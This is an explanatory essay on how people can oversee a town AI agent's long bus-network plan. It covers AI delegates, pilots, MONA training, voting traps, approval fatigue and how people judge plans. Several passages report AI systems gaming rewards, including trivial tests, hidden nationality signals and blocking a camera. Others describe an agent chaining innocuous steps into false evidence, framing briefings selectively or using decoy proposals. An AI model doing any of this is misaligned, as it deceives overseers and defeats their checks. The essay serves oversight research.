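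Across 5,947 simulated discussions, delegates had more influence if they were instructed to write longer messages or to be less cooperative, and if they spoke later in each round. Stating preferences in numbers also helped, but less so when delegates exaggerated the numbers. Whether a delegate relied on logic or on personal stories made no significant difference. Delegates running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those running on Mistral Large had the least.

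In a second run of 6,000 discussions, which used only Google's Gemini models, people's preferred budgets had an average similarity of 75.0 with their own group's result and 68.8 with the results of groups in which they had no delegate. Having a delegate therefore raised similarity by about 6 points. Each additional 10 words per message added 0.36 points, so a delegate who wrote 100 words per message instead of 5 would add about 3.4 points, more than half the gain from having a delegate at all.

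If every resident discovered this, all the delegates would become long-winded and stubborn, and nobody would gain an advantage. But the taxi company's staff might discover it first. The researchers suggest giving each delegate a fixed number of turns to use at any point, but they haven't tested this.

### What 746 people thought of their delegates

In the preregistered part of the study, 746 American participants each went through three processes in random order. In direct discussion, the participant debated the budget with four AI agents that played other people. In the delegate process, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then took part in the discussion without the participant. In the single-AI process, one model interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews and wrote the budget by itself.

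| | Direct discussion | AI delegate | Single AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction in a final comparison (out of 10) | 7.6 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| Satisfaction questionnaire, lead over single AI | 0.38 | 0.26 | – |
| Fairness questionnaire, lead over single AI | 0.30 | 0.25 | – |

The last two rows are standardized differences. On the questionnaires, delegates closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between a single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The remaining difference in fairness could be due to chance. In the final comparison, delegates closed only about half of the gap (0.8 of 1.5 points).

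Participants generally agreed that their delegate represented them accurately. Some still felt they had lost control, and one wrote that the delegate had been "steamrolled". Participants with less cooperative delegates were more inclined to prefer using a delegate over speaking for themselves, so residents might choose stubborn delegates even if nobody told them that stubbornness works.

These results concern satisfaction with budget allocations. The budgets had no right answer, and nobody had a plan to study, so a council can't learn from the experiment whether delegates would judge 300 steps well. The researchers say delegates might be most useful on technical subjects that people would need training to discuss, but they didn't test any. "Direct discussion" also involved no other humans, and when the researchers asked participants to compare delegates with a discussion among people, opinion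 split evenly.

### Predicting what a person would choose

A delegate has to guess what its resident would say about questions the interview didn't cover. There is some evidence that language models can do this. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) used policies from the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election, and found that models predicted individuals' choices better than political orientation did. Political orientation is a fairly weak baseline, since many voters disagree with their own side about something.

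Park and colleagues, in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), used much richer information. They interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and built an AI simulation of each person. The simulations matched people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. If a resident gives the same answer twice 80% of the time, such a simulation would match her answers about 68% of the time.

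Both results concern familiar political questions. Predicting how an older resident would react to a particular hill between her flat and the new stop is likely to be harder. Errors in these predictions may also not cancel out across the town. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and they tended to show less variety than human moral views do. The November study also cites Taubenfeld and colleagues (2024), who found that agents with assigned political positions drifted towards their model's own leanings as they debated. If a thousand delegates all run on one model, they could all lean the same way.

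### Who writes the briefing

Representatives can study only what they are given. The Cambridge board may have agreed with the scientists because the residents understood the evidence, or because the scientists had supplied most of it. In Snohomish, one member complained that the organisers kept steering the group away from the environmental cost of data centres. The organisers replied that they had to keep to the *remit*, the question the county had asked. Both may be right, but whoever wrote the remit had already decided most of what the assembly would discuss.

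The choice of witnesses also matters. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, the Snohomish assembly's witnesses included university experts, a technology executive, a city councillor who also works for Dell, and a former Norwegian prime minister who happened to be in town. The agent is the obvious choice to write the briefing on the bus plan, because nobody else knows the plan as well. But it could then steer the panel by framing the plan selectively, without saying anything false.

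The usual remedy is to have outsiders check the material. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 deliberative poll of 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents. Companies including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal were partners, but academics and nonprofits vetted the briefing for balance. Participants were wary of agents in medicine and finance but became more open to them if people had to approve an action before the agent completed it, which is at least not simply the answer a company would have written for them.

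Vetting catches one-sided claims better than it catches omitted subjects, so a town could also let each group of residents call a witness and let an AI critic from a rival developer write a second briefing. To measure how much the choice of briefing affects the vote, the council could give half of the participants the agent's version and the other half the critic's, then compare the votes. With 20 people in each half, only a difference of about 30 percentage points or more could be distinguished from chance. With 250 in each half, about 9 points would be enough, so this test needs a deliberative poll rather than an assembly.

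### When the panel no longer resembles the public

Representatives become less like the people they represent as they learn more. Suppose 45% of the town supports the bus plan, and support on the panel rises from 45% to 70%. Supporters of deliberative polling would say the panel is meant to show what residents would think if they had the time. Opponents of the plan would say the 40 panelists came to think like the experts they spent three weekends with.

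Some of the change may come from the particular people in the room. Goyal and colleagues analysed discussions in 116 small groups and found that opinions moved towards whatever position speakers in that group had supported. Even participants who hadn't spoken on the topic shifted this way, though slightly less. Encouragingly, the link was stronger when speakers gave reasons and examples. Bringing up new information made no comparable difference. The event had no control group, so the researchers can't prove that the speeches caused the change. Still, a town would do well to run several small groups in parallel and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

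Organizers can also take the panel's ideas back to the wider public. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a trial of this in Camden, a London borough. More than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them in social care, and 41 of them then discussed it in three online sessions. The wider public responded to their ideas, and the small group was to meet again to reach its conclusions. If the public still rejects an idea after reading the panel's reasons, the council learns something that a poll or an assembly alone would not have shown.

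### Interviews that go out of date

A human panel member can react when a critic reveals that the Millside estate will lose its bus stop, but a delegate has only an interview from before anyone knew this. If a Millside resident told it in March that she wanted shorter waits, the delegate might argue in June for a plan that removes her stop.

The delegate could go back and ask her. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes Habermolt, a debate system whose users can read what their delegate said and correct it at any time. But corrections work only if people read the transcripts, and delegates are appealing largely because residents don't have time for that. A sensible compromise would be for the delegate to contact its resident only when a new fact might reverse her answer, although it would need to know her well to recognise such a fact.

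Delegation may also deprive people of the chance to change their own minds. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise AI simulations that replace citizens' participation with a representation of their views. The November study suggests the loss may be modest for short tasks. Participants changed their preferred budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points after the delegate process, compared with 15.4 after direct discussion. But the study didn't measure what participants learned, which is what makes a change of mind valuable.

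AI can instead help people prepare to speak for themselves. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection (2026)*, some participants used an AI system to reflect on an issue before discussing it with a group. Over the study, their opinions moved by an average of 0.73 on its scale, compared with 0.79 in the control group, and in a similar direction. The AI system therefore doesn't seem to have pushed them towards a conclusion. A town could give its panel this kind of help with a whole new bus network, and leave delegates to handle changes too small to justify a panel meeting for three weekends.

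## The case for smaller and reversible plans

Consequence reports, critics and panels all help people deal with a plan that is too long to follow. The council could also tell the agent to propose only plans that people can follow. For example, instead of redesigning the whole bus network, the agent could propose changing one route for twelve weeks. Residents could then ride the new buses and decide whether they like them without relying on a forecast.

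A trial improves the estimates for both halves of the earlier formula for a plan's value. The council can measure waits that the agent could only predict, and an older resident who was unsure whether losing her stop was worth −5 or −10 can try the longer walk. A trial also reduces the harm from mistakes. Suppose a new network is worth +4 to the town if the agent's forecast is right and −8 if it is wrong, and the forecast has a 60% chance of being right. Adopting the network for good has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 8 = −0.8, so the town should refuse. If the council can find out in a trial whether the forecast is right, and go back at a loss of 1 if it is wrong, the expected value is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 2.

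### One route for twelve weeks

The bus plan can start with a *pilot*, a small trial before the full change. For twelve weeks, the agent alters only the route from the Millside estate to the centre. Buses run more often, the last one leaves at 01:00, and two stops close. This takes about 20 of the plan's 300 steps. The council covers the two stops rather than removing them and hires night drivers on temporary contracts, so that it can restore the old service within days.

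Before the pilot starts, the agent writes down its forecasts. If it predicts 11-minute waits and passengers wait 14 minutes, the town learns about this route and about how far to trust the agent's other predictions. The town also compares the route with a second one that stays the same. If the number of older passengers falls by 15% on the Millside route and by 5% on the other, the changes probably account for about 10 points of the drop.

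*Staged approval* means the agent needs fresh permission before it moves to the next route. A *stopping rule* is a condition, set in advance, that would end the trial, such as average waits above 20 minutes. The rule should allow for chance variation. If each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, twelve independent checks have a 46% chance of at least one. Requiring two bad weeks in a row cuts the chance of ending the trial by mistake to under 3%.

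A trial on one route will leave some questions open. The council may find four drivers willing to work nights but not forty. The new charging schedule may work only if the whole fleet changes over, and few people will sell their car because of a twelve-week trial. If the agent chose the route, it could pick the one where its plan works best, so the council should choose the route, perhaps by lot.

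Reversing a plan doesn't always reverse its effects. If a trial closes a bus stop, an older resident who gives up going out may not start again when the stop reopens. And some projects, such as a tram line, are of little use until they are nearly complete.

### Keeping other people's options open

Developers can also train an agent to avoid closing off other people's options. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) did this by adding other agents' rewards, multiplied by a "caring coefficient", to the agent's own. In one simulation, two agents each had to build a box in a factory that had a single key. With a coefficient of zero, the first agent left with the key and scored −24, while the second was stuck and scored −123. Once the coefficient exceeded about 0.011, the first agent returned the key, which lowered its own score by 1 point and raised the second agent's by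 90.

This version requires some idea of what other people want. Alamdari and colleagues also describe another that rewards the agent for leaving other people able to start tasks they might want to do. A transport agent could lose points for each home whose residents can no longer reach the hospital by bus, whether or not they plan to go.

An agent whose objective covers only the person it helps can easily get in someone else's way. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one user on a small grid shared with a bystander. They measured how much the bystander's actions affected what happened next, and compared this with the bystander's influence when the assistant acted at random. Depending on the assistant's abilities and objective, the bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the layouts. The worst results came from an assistant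 that guessed the user's goal and could freeze the bystander in place. Giving the bystander's influence equal weight in the objective increased it in 52% of the layouts where an assistant had reduced it, but the user earned significantly less reward.

With weights like these, a large enough gain for one person can still outweigh another's loss. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective that limits such trades. They measure a person's power by how many different goals the person could attain. In a simple case where person *h* can reliably attain any one of $k_h$ goals, and with one parameter set to 1, the power of the whole group is

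$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h \frac{1}{k_h}$$

Suppose an older resident and a shift worker can each reach four places by bus. The sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so *P* is 1. If the older resident can now reach only two places, her term alone is 1/2, and *P* stays below 1 however many places the shift worker gains. The formula works somewhat like a veto for people who stand to lose a lot, without anyone having to ask them to vote. But it treats all goals alike, so losing the bus to the clinic counts the same as losing the bus to the cinema. Heitzig and Potham derive it from axioms and have not yet tested it at scale.

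### Rewarding foresight instead of results

A plan made of small steps can still be harmful if the agent combines steps that look harmless on their own. For example, in step 40 the agent might change which buses the sensors count, and in step 200 it might use the sensor data as evidence that waits have fallen. An officer who reviewed the two steps months apart could approve both.

*Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA) is a training method that removes the incentive for such combinations. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to choose each step for the sake of its own reward and all the rewards that follow. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's forecast:

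$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + \sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + A_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the immediate reward for step *t*, *T* is the last step, γ is the discount factor, and $A_t$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The optimization is myopic (short-sighted) because nothing that happens after a step affects its score, but the approval is non-myopic because the overseer looks ahead when giving it. In the example, ordinary training would reward step 40 for making step 200 possible. Under MONA, the reward for step 40 depends only on how valuable an officer thinks it is, and an officer who sees no reason to change the sensors would give it no reward.

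Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings:

- *Programming.* A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. The MONA model got a lower score in training but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of thorough tests.
- *Loans.* A model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, for instance by describing an English applicant more negatively than an otherwise identical Welsh one. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.
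- *A camera.* In a simple grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. An agent that planned far ahead learned to block the camera and push in two boxes for double the reward. The MONA agent pushed in one.

In all three settings, MONA stopped the cheating without anyone having to detect it. But the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later called it brilliant, and a MONA agent would probably never have learned it. The town might likewise miss an excellent bus network because no officer could see how its first step would help.

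An inaccurate overseer can reduce performance much further. When *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) revisited the camera task, the agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time with perfect approval. When a trained model supplied the approval, the best version never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. The training runs were very short, so the agent may not have had time to learn.

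MONA also does not stop the agent from cheating within a single step or exaggerating a step's value to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend steps no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because developers could still mostly detect and correct those systems' cheating.

MONA seems to conflict with running pilots, because pilots are valuable for their results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the job, and the hidden signals came back. For the same reason, they are wary of the hindsight ratings that Liang and colleagues used to train chatbots. They also warn that a prediction market would be a risky overseer, since traders who noticed a trick that raises the measured reward would bid up the price. The town can probably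 still learn from its pilot if it uses the results to judge the next proposal and the developer doesn't use them to score the step that produced them.

### A majority for every step and a loss for everyone

Deciding step by step creates a problem for groups that a single person doesn't have. Suppose the agent proposes three changes, each of which helps two groups a little and hurts the third a lot:

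| | Shift workers | School families | Older residents | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change 1 | +1 | +1 | −3 | 2 to 1 for |
| Change 2 | +1 | −3 | +1 | 2 to 1 for |
| Change 3 | −3 | +1 | +1 | 2 to 1 for |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

If the groups are equal in size, every change wins a majority, and after three votes everybody is worse off. Predicting this doesn't help unless the groups can make a binding deal, because two groups gain from change 3 whatever happened before. Reversibility doesn't help much either. Undoing any one change would give one group 3 points and cost the other two 1 point each, so a majority would vote to keep each change.

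The trap depends on counting votes while ignoring how much people gain or lose. Each change has a total value of −1, so a council that added up the groups' values would reject all three. But adding them up requires honest answers and numbers that are comparable between groups.

If residents vote on all three changes as a package, everyone votes no. But they have to understand the whole package in advance, and the council was using small steps so that they wouldn't have to. A package can also pass with a harmful change in it because the other changes are popular.

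The council could keep a running account of how far each group has moved from where it started. After two changes, shift workers are at +2 and the other two groups are at −2 each, so a vote to return to the original network would pass by 2 to 1. Returning is possible only if both changes are still reversible, and the town would need a rule against starting again with change 1, which would still have a majority. Alternatively, the council could refuse any change that leaves a group more than 2 points below its starting level. This rule would block all three changes, but it would also block a change worth +10 to two groups and −3 to the third.

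The account has to record the size of each loss. Researchers on *perpetual voting*, which deals with long series of votes, have mostly studied a different danger. *Perpetual Voting* (2021) describes it as a majority dictating every decision while some voters lose every time. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) explains one remedy, which gives people more weight the more often they have lost. Suppose each group's weight is one plus its number of past defeats. Change 1 passes by 2 to 1, change 2 by 3 to 1 and change 3 by 4 to 1, because earlier losers use their extra weight to support the next harmful change. Bachmann and colleagues describe a similar standard of fairness over time, under which a group with x% of the stakeholders should influence at least x% of decisions. Each group here is a third of the town and gets its way in two votes out of three, so the votes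 meet that standard even though every group ends up worse off.

A *veto* would let any group block a change that hurts it, so older residents would stop change 1 and the other groups would stop changes 2 and 3. But if each change instead gave +3 to two groups and −1 to the third, vetoes would block all three changes, even though together they would leave every group 5 points better off. A group could also threaten a veto to extract concessions. The council could limit each group to one veto a year, which would encourage groups to save it for serious losses, but an agent that wanted a particular change could first propose a decoy to get a group to use its veto. Changing how many votes a proposal needs may also affect what a well-informed adviser chooses to tell the voters.

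The choice among these isn't mine to make, but a running account with a scheduled vote on whether to return to the old service seems the best fit for the bus town's pilot, because the pilot keeps that service available. A veto makes more sense for changes the town can't undo.

### Approval fatigue

Smaller steps also mean more requests for approval. AI agents that help programmers often ask permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

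According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the company tested whether people notice the dangerous ones. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one request for a clearly dangerous command during a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

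Anthropic published these figures to support making the automated check the default, and the testers had less to lose than most programmers because they weren't working on their own projects. But Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) got similar results when they surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. In that survey, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help, since the figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents and 43% among those who didn't.

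People struggle to evaluate agents' plans partly because they are asked bad questions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that requests should make clear whether an action is recoverable. For example, a council officer could answer "Close the only stop on the Millside estate, which the council can reopen within a day?" but would learn very little from "Approve step 212?"

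The town should therefore ask people a few questions about each stage and leave the individual steps to automated critics. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests they look harder at larger questions. The council could also make it easy for residents to interrupt the plan. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. A rule that any 200 residents can pause a stage would let them interrupt in the same way, without anyone having to read 300 requests.

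### The price of waiting

Caution delays the benefits of good plans. Suppose the full network would be worth 1 point a month, and the council introduces it in ten equal stages of three months each. If each stage's benefit starts when the stage ends, the town gets 13.5 points over the first 30 months, instead of the 30 it would get if the full network were running from the start.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of delay will put companies at a competitive disadvantage. As AI systems come to make better and faster decisions, companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose out to those that hand control to AI, until few careful companies are left. People might notice and try to resist, but the companies that benefit could spend their profits on shaping politics and public opinion. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*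 (2020) had earlier raised a narrower version of this worry, warning that penalties for side effects can reduce an agent's performance and so tempt developers to cut corners.

Programming shows signs of this pressure. Anthropic reports that business users who let its agent run without asking permission complete about 25% more code changes, although those users may have been faster anyway. One of its customers adopted the automated check because tired engineers were starting to bypass permissions altogether.

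Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that such scenarios leave out how societies push back. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, feedback always makes the problem worse, but people have often organised against technologies they disliked or changed how they used them. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline is inevitable, though it doesn't show that resistance would come in time or have the right target.

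The programming evidence also supports a less gloomy reading. Competition displaced human approval, but an automated check replaced it and, in Anthropic's tests, caught far more dangerous commands than people did. However, people lose their say over matters of value, such as whether later buses are worth a longer walk.

A town with a single bus operator can wait longer than a software company can. It might still feel some pressure if a neighbouring town let its agent rebuild the whole network at once and got better buses two years sooner. A national rule requiring trials would remove that pressure for towns, but companies that compete across borders would need an international agreement.

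## Whether people judge outcomes better than plans

Consequence reports and public aims depend on the assumption that people judge outcomes better than plans. Panels of representatives partly depend on it too, since they do best when they weigh trade-offs and leave critics to check the steps. Supporters of AI critics and of small plans don't need the assumption, because they think people can judge a plan with help or if it is short enough.

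The assumption is that people judge plans poorly and judge outcomes better. Researchers have mostly tested these two claims separately, and have found stronger support for the first.

### Choosing between two plans

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can tell which of two plans will help them. The researchers built an interface called Planorama, where 126 people worked on 300 multi-step maths and trivia questions. Language models wrote two plans for each question. Participants picked the plan they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately, then received one of the two at random and followed it step by step. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan.

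The researchers used item response theory to work out which plan in each pair was more helpful. This method, from educational testing, separates the difficulty of a task from the skill of the person doing it. Without it, a poor plan could look good because skilled participants happened to receive it.

The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions (guessing would get 50%). AI systems were not much better at predicting which plan would help people. The best predictor was how well an AI agent did with the same plan, which picked the more helpful plan just under 63% of the time on trivia. People did about as well with plans they had rejected as with plans they had chosen, so differences in taste don't explain the result.

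Participants tended to prefer plans with fewer steps. This preference was sometimes justified, since shorter plans helped with trivia, though not with maths. Brevity and other surface features together explained only 12% to 14% of the variation in participants' preferences.

Familiar methods also misled people. One question gave a basketball player's total points over 15 games and her other scoring per game, then asked how many three-pointers she averaged per game. Most participants preferred a plan that used season totals and divided at the end to one that worked out the points per game first. Only 30% of those who followed the preferred plan got the answer right on the first try, while everyone who followed the other plan did.

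The study probably somewhat understates how well people judge plans. Each plan had only about seven attempts on average, so the researchers must sometimes have labelled the wrong plan as more helpful, which would pull even a good judge's score towards 50%. But Balepur and colleagues also found a limit to what reading a plan can reveal. When they examined 100 failed attempts with unhelpful plans, most of the failures came from carrying out a correct step badly. A council officer could likewise find nothing wrong with a new roster that drivers will keep misreading.

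### Trusting a plan that looks sensible

People who oversee an agent usually see one plan and have to decide whether to trust it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people and an agent that handled six everyday tasks in a simulation. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, and some could correct the agent as it carried out each step. Three of the six original plans had flaws.

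Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted trust as justified only if the plan was flawless. By this standard, 75% to 97% of people judged a flawless plan correctly, depending on the task and the group, but only 3% to 27% judged a flawed plan correctly. The overall average was 50%, which is what people would have scored by trusting every plan.

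The results for the 63 people who could not intervene at all show how little their trust depended on what the plan would achieve:

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Agent got the right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
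| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

The table also shows a weakness in the researchers' standard. The credit card repayment plan had flaws but usually worked, so people who trusted it were not really wrong. The trip plan was sound, but the agent nearly always chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Someone who could spot every flaw in a plan would still have misjudged how both would turn out.

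Editing the plans improved the currency plan, which had combined two transactions in one step, but it damaged the sound plans and slightly lowered the average quality. Letting people correct the agent while it worked helped most with the trip, where the success rate rose from 6% to 23%. By then, they could compare an actual itinerary with the request.

Prompting people to think harder about a plan has had unclear results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans for writing tasks, some of which contained errors the researchers had added. Before giving feedback, some participants had to name an assumption behind a step, or imagine that an important step had failed. Those who named assumptions gave the most accurate feedback in the raw figures, but the least accurate after a statistical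 adjustment for differences between people and tasks.

People judge plans better when the plans are short and the rules are simple. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people judged plans for a robot that moved balls between rooms. Each participant saw plans from a conventional planning program, which was always right, and from three versions of a language model, which were right half the time. People correctly judged an average of 1.52 out of 2 plans from the basic language model, and 1.76 out of 2 when the model's plans came with an explanation.

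This doesn't show that explanations help people find errors, because the explanations began by saying whether the plan was correct. People who saw an explanation read it before deciding, while those who saw the basic plans decided first and then learned only that the plan was "correct" or "wrong". The study therefore did not compare explanations with descriptions of a plan's consequences. The 76% accuracy without any help is more useful, and it supports the case for keeping plans small.

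All three 2025 studies used models that are now old. The study by He and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and the Planorama plans came from models released in 2024. Today's agents would probably avoid most of these mistakes, so trusting them blindly would do less harm. But their plans can be far longer, and their remaining mistakes are probably harder to see. People's ability to read plans has presumably not improved as fast as the agents have.

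### Checking results instead of steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison between steps and outcomes. Twelve people checked answers that a web-browsing agent had already produced. Sometimes they saw a flowchart of the agent's actions, and sometimes a checklist of what a correct answer required, along with the assumptions the agent had made. They caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart and 65% with the checklist.

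People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because each box can look sensible even if the agent did that step badly. In an earlier test, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. It often couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated one instead, and only half the people in those cases noticed.

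The comparison is too small to be strong evidence. The two displays also came with different questions, and people spent longer on the checklist. The researchers then built a full interface based on the checklist and tested it with 12 people, who found errors faster but not more accurately. Those who missed an error were more confident than before.

Data from He and colleagues also suggest that people judge outcomes better than plans. Among the people who could not intervene, 51% of judgments about plans were correct by the researchers' standard. After the agent had carried out the plans, 66% of judgments about whether the result was correct were right, compared with the 54% that always trusting the agent would have scored. But only 37% were right about the trip to Japan, even though people could check the wrong itinerary.

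Seeing a result helps people judge an agent's work only if the result makes the problem visible. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and people readily noticed. In others, the code passed the check but broke one of the requirements. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions, yet they missed the defect in 43 of 71 cases. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they missed. People who found the defect had spent nearly twice as long on the task as people who missed it.

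Like a passed check, a consequence report with good figures for waits and cost may reassure residents about things nobody measured, such as walking distances.

Developers already rely heavily on finished work to oversee agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that the developers it studied did little monitoring while their agents worked, and that reviewing the output was the most visible form of oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests why. To approve an agent's steps responsibly, a person has to anticipate side effects while keeping track of the agent's goals, its progress and what it has already done. Current interfaces don't support that much mental work.

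### When the question shapes the answer

All these tasks had right answers. Residents judging a consequence report also have to decide how much they care about each outcome, and psychologists have long doubted that people have settled views on this. They argue that people often construct a preference while answering, using whatever the question brings to mind.

The classic evidence is the *preference reversal*. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, offered 261 students pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a lower chance of a large one. For example, the safer bet might offer a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the riskier one a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. Students often chose the safer bet but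 put a higher price on the riskier one, so choosing and pricing ranked the same bets in opposite orders.

Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that people naming a price for a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually not far enough, whereas people choosing between bets have no such starting point.

The finding has replicated well. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*). In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the pattern by paying people according to their answers. Among people who chose the safer bet, 56% priced the other bet higher without these payments, and 70% did with them.

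A council could run into this problem if it asked residents about two bus networks, one that would almost certainly cut waits slightly and another with a one-in-three chance of providing buses all night. Residents might vote for the first but say they would pay more for the second.

*Framing* can have a similar effect. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the certain programme when the options were stated as lives saved, but only 22% did when the same options were stated as deaths. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 with more than 6,000 people and found a clear effect about half as large.

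Researchers disagree about how irrational this is. David Mandel argued in 2014 that many people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two descriptions are not equivalent. The effect vanished in his experiments when he wrote "exactly 200", but other researchers have since found it even with exact wording. A report can avoid the ambiguity by giving both numbers, such as 7,800 homes with a stop nearby and 2,200 without.

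People can also be *insensitive to scale*. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average, they would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Critics noted that the survey also described these numbers as shares of the bird population, from much less than 1% to about 2%, so people may have reasonably seen little difference. Desvousges and two co-authors reviewed more than 100 similar studies in 2012. About a third showed clear sensitivity to scale, a smaller share showed none, and the rest were mixed.

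Swing weights for the bus plan are only meaningful if people respond to the amounts involved. But an older resident might give access the same weight whether 600 or 1,200 homes lose their stop.

People may also misreport what drives their choices. In Lai, Buçinca and colleagues' *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), 50 people compared situations in which they might want AI help with writing. They ranked urgency as their most important reason, but it did not predict their choices at all, while the effort of writing the text did. Asking residents to choose between outcomes may therefore reveal more than asking them which attributes matter.

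### What this means for consequence reports

None of this evidence shows that people should judge plans instead. A resident's unsteady values are a problem whether she judges a plan's steps or its outcomes, but with a consequence report she doesn't have to forecast the outcomes herself. It should therefore lead to better judgments as long as its forecast is better than hers. It could lead to worse ones if the agent's forecast is badly wrong or leaves out something she would have noticed in the steps, such as the closure of her own stop.

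People's views about outcomes also aren't arbitrary. In the heart transplant study, people's earlier answers predicted most of their new ones. But even consistent answers might change if the researchers asked a different type of question.

### Caring how the town gets there

People sometimes prefer one plan to another because of how it works, even when they predict its results correctly. Economists use the term *procedural utility* for the value people place on how something happens, apart from the result. For instance, a parent might object to phone tracking even if it shortens waits and nobody ever misuses the data.

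Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer looked for procedural utility in Switzerland, where some cantons give citizens more direct votes than others. In a survey of about 6,000 residents, they found people were happier in cantons with more direct democracy. Foreigners, who get the same public services but can't vote, benefited less, which suggests that citizens valued taking part as well as the results. Later researchers found the link was not robust once they accounted for differences in language and religion between cantons, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

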